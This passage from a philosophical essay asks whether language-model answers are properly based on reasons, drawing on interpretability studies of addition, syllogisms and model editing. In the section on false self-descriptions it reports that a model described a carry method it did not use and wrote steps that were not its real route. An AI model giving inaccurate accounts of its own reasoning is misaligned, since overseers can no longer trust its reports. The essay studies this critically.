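Accepting the user's suggestion of 4 can be reasonable if the user is usually right about cosines, just as it can be reasonable to trust a colleague's calculation. The suggestion is then an ordinary reason, and it produces the answer in a fairly ordinary way. The written steps are at fault because they look like an independent check and so seem to give the reader a second reason to believe the answer. McCain's account has trouble here because it counts only direct causes. If the suggestion affects the answer only through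 the written 0.8, the account implies that the answer is based on 0.8 and not on the suggestion, which is the same impression the misleading steps give.

Syllogisms are hard to classify for another reason. The invented model described earlier accepted a valid argument about dogs because of both its form and its plausible conclusion, and would have accepted it even if the form had been invalid. McCain's conditions imply that the model's verdict is based on the form, because when plausibility is set to a neutral value, the form alone is enough for "valid", and removing the form then changes the verdict. A simple dispositional account implies that the verdict isn't based on the form, because the model wouldn't revise it on discovering that the form was invalid. McCain seems right about what contributed to this verdict, but the disposition matters more for deciding whether to rely on the model's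 next one.

None of this makes the syllogism case deviant. Plausibility is a bad reason for calling an argument valid, and it pushes towards "valid" alongside the form. The chain would be deviant only if the form itself caused the verdict in the wrong way. The circuit in GPT-2 Medium might turn out to be an example, since it responds to a term that both premises share. If it completed arguments just as readily when the shared term supported no conclusion, its correct completions would depend on part of the form but not on what makes the argument valid.

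Haiku's question about chest pain is the best candidate for a deviant chain among the cases that researchers have traced. If Haiku just associates hearts with chests, the patient's signs of heart failure led it to a good question, but not because the answer would help distinguish two diagnoses. Any heart condition would then prompt the same question, much as any equally frightening thought would have loosened the climber's hands. This is a suspicion based on only one graph, and it could easily be wrong.

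### Does a false self-description matter?

None of the four questions is about what the model reports, so Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1 doesn't affect the verdict on its addition. The explanation doesn't matter on the causal theories of McCain and Turri either. Haiku adds the same way across thousands of sums, which easily meets Turri's requirement of a settled habit of thought.

On a purely doxastic account, describing the column method could make Haiku's answer count as based on a carry that had no part in producing it. Once Haiku has written out the method, it has a good argument for 95 and, if it believes anything, presumably believes that the argument supports 95, which is all the account requires. Haiku is then in much the same position as Lehrer's lawyer, with its estimate and lookup in place of the tarot cards and the column method in place of the complicated argument. The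 closest match is Korcz's version, in which the cards are completely reliable. Swain's theory might give the same result if the column method would have produced 95 with the usual route disabled, but nobody seems to have tested this with Haiku.

The belief about support that Ye requires can be very simple, so a feature that turns 6 and 9 into "ends in 5" might qualify. It might equally be a mere widget, in Miracchi Titus and Carter's sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss Paul Boghossian's more demanding requirement that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. Haiku's description counts against its meeting this requirement, because the steps it presents as justifying 95 aren't the ones it used. Haiku may also not meet Moore's requirement that people can, at least in principle, become aware of their reasons.

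These requirements would exclude many people too. The participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave reasons that hadn't caused their choices, but it would be odd to conclude that they had chosen for no reason. A false description is a good reason to distrust the model's other descriptions of itself, but it is weak evidence that the route was bad. Steps that the model writes *before* answering are different because they can become part of the route, as the 0.8 probably did in the cosine problem.

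### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz accept that models understand some things but doubt that this makes them trustworthy. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. Some repeat memorised text, some rely on crude associations, and others apply general principles. A correct answer doesn't reveal which mechanisms produced it, and even if a good mechanism exists, bad ones may override it next time. Beckmann and Queloz therefore argue that success alone can't justify trust in a model.

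They support this picture with work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a text the model could consult.

Beckmann and Queloz agree that people, like language models, rely on rules of thumb and run several mental processes at once. But they think people can also notice a rule of thumb, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think this search for simple explanations is part of what earns people trust.

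People and models may differ less than this suggests. People often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so they often fail to override a crude cue. Models can sometimes override one too, since step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-14B's content effect. That doesn't show that Qwen looks for simpler explanations, but it weakens the claim that shallower habits keep a model from using whatever reasoning it can do.

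A large number of parallel mechanisms isn't a fault in itself. Beckmann and Queloz's own best example of a model grasping a principle is a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113, where the numbers start again from 0 after 112. For 55 + 71, the ordinary sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The model places numbers on circles and adds their angles. On the slowest circle, 12 and 14 score almost as high as 13. Faster circles separate 13 from its neighbours more clearly but also give high scores to wrong answers further away. The model combines circles at five different speeds, and only 13 scores well on all of them. Together the circles form a method that works for every sum, although none of them is good enough alone.

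Whether the mechanisms' errors cancel matters more. Errors on one circle are corrected by the others, and in Haiku the last digit corrects the estimate. But plausibility biases the model toward accepting every argument with a believable conclusion, so a second cue of the same kind would make the bias worse.

Success can also be enough when the tests cover everything the model will have to do. A person who needs only sums of two numbers below 100 can rely on Haiku, which got them all right, without knowing how it adds. Beckmann and Queloz's argument is much stronger for the vast range of untested questions, where a mechanism that was harmless in testing may determine the answer.

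### An argument that models lack proper basing altogether

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) draws the broader conclusion that the outputs of language models systematically lack a proper basing relation. He gave a model two tasks in which it had to state a hypothesis and choose an action. In one, it chose settings for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, to make code run faster. In the other, it adjusted the training of a neural network.

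| Task | Actions that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network training | 60% | 90% |

On one compiler problem, the model proposed vectorisation to reduce cache misses, which force a processor to fetch data from slower memory. The code ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. While tuning a neural network, the model correctly worked out that a switch of training method had made the process unstable. It then limited the size of the gradients, but the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori argues that the first action succeeded despite a faulty explanation, while the second failed despite an accurate diagnosis. He concludes that understanding did not lead to success in either case.

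But the percentages measure whether hypotheses were true and whether actions worked, not whether the actions were based on the hypotheses. People often act on false beliefs. A doctor who bled patients to balance their humours based the treatment on a false theory. Likewise, the model may have chosen vectorisation because it expected fewer cache misses, and been lucky that the change helped in some other way. In the second example, limiting the gradients is a standard response to unstable ones, so the action looks very much as though it was based on the diagnosis, even though it didn't work.

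Chacón Sartori's result depends partly on his definition of proper basing, which requires correct actions to flow from correct explanations. A well-reasoned failure therefore lacks proper basing by definition. An experimenter could test for basing in the usual sense by changing the diagnosis, either in the text or inside the model, and checking whether the choice of action changed with it.

He also reports that the model did worse when it received longer histories of feedback, and argues that outputs based on accumulated evidence should have improved. But if the extra feedback made the outputs worse, it must have affected them, so the model seems to have used the evidence badly rather than failed to use it.

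Chacón Sartori's comparison with human skill is more useful. A master craftsman may know where to strike without being able to explain why, and Chacón Sartori still credits him with basing, even though there is no explanation for the action to flow from. He calls language models the reverse, with explanations but no underlying skill. Haiku's addition doesn't fit that description, because Haiku adds reliably but gives a fluent explanation that is wrong, so a bad explanation doesn't show that the skill is missing.

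Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks can show only that such mismatches are possible. Millière and Buckner survey studies that better support part of his view. In these studies, the logical validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. In those models, at least, the written argument can't have justified the answer.

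### Beliefs, tacit knowledge and answers

Language models may have no beliefs to base on reasons. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) hold in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that language models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. If they are right, asking whether a model's belief is properly based makes no more sense than asking the same about a thermometer. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared research on language models with the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge and found gaps and inconsistencies in how the research uses the term.

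Philosophers disagree widely about whether models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner discuss some who consider the idea a category mistake. Cappelen and Dever argue that people correctly describe models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have robust internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. Chalmers suggests looking for more general states that resemble beliefs without having every feature specific to human beliefs.

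Even if models have beliefs, they are hard to find. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should track the truth, cohere with the model's other representations, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model does. Current methods don't meet this standard. In one test, probes that had learned to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

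The last requirement creates a problem for the idea of a bypass. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation generally require a system to use the information that a state carries. By that standard, a bridge entity that a probe can read but the model never uses isn't represented at all. The model can't ignore evidence it doesn't have, whereas Barry has his exam results. The best reply is that a model may use the same internal pattern on other occasions. In the small model that linked a directly to c, the high score for b is unused when the question asks for c, but it produces the answer when the question asks for b. A bypass is then closer to Barry's case, because the evidence is available to the model but unused on this question.

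Budding offers a way to discuss what models know without deciding whether they believe it. She adopts Martin Davies's 1990 account of *tacit knowledge*, on which a system can know a rule without having it written down anywhere. The account mainly requires that the system's responses to inputs involving the same fact have a common internal cause. A model with tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is would use the same internal structure to answer every question about its location, while a model that had memorised its answers would have a separate route for each sentence.

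An intervention can distinguish a shared structure from separately memorised answers. Changing a shared structure should change all the related answers, while changing one memorised answer should leave the others alone. Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to differently worded prompts and left most unrelated facts intact. A later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't reliably show where the shared structure is.

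Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 fits this account because it contributes to sums, observation times and the years of journal volumes. The small models that memorised a fact about each person's friend, without learning to combine facts, lack such a shared structure. But the image model's watermark detector was also a common cause, shared by every picture of a horse in the collection, so a shared structure isn't enough to rule out a shortcut. We also have to check whether the structure tracks what makes the answer correct.

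Budding allows that tacit knowledge may not count as belief, because people are often unaware of it, can use it only in particular circumstances, and may lack the concepts to express it, as with the grammar of their own language. Millière and Buckner make a similarly modest claim about Othello-GPT. They build on work by Yildirim and Paul to define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and affects behaviour. Othello-GPT's representation of the board appears to meet this definition, although there is no evidence that the model uses it to plan ahead.

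Another approach, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Nicholas Shea, is to distinguish transitions that depend on the particular contents involved from those that follow a procedure that would work for any contents. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate deviant routes from non-deviant ones. Looking up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 depends on those particular digits, but it is still a good step in a sum.

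All the verdicts in the table still hold if "answer" replaces "belief", because the four questions concern only evidence, routes and answers. The suspicion about chest pain also still holds. But claims about what the model is entitled to believe, or whether it appreciates its reasons, would have to be dropped, including Ye's requirement that the belief about support be justified.

The replacement also removes the difference between forming a belief and keeping it. Anna holds her belief for weeks, and she can give it up when she hears that the examiner mixed up the scripts. An answer is a single event, so the corresponding test is to add such news to the prompt and compare the new answer with the old one. The question about tigers also changes, because only the weights persist from the model's training to its answer, not a belief. Whether an old reason still counts depends on what training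 left in the weights.
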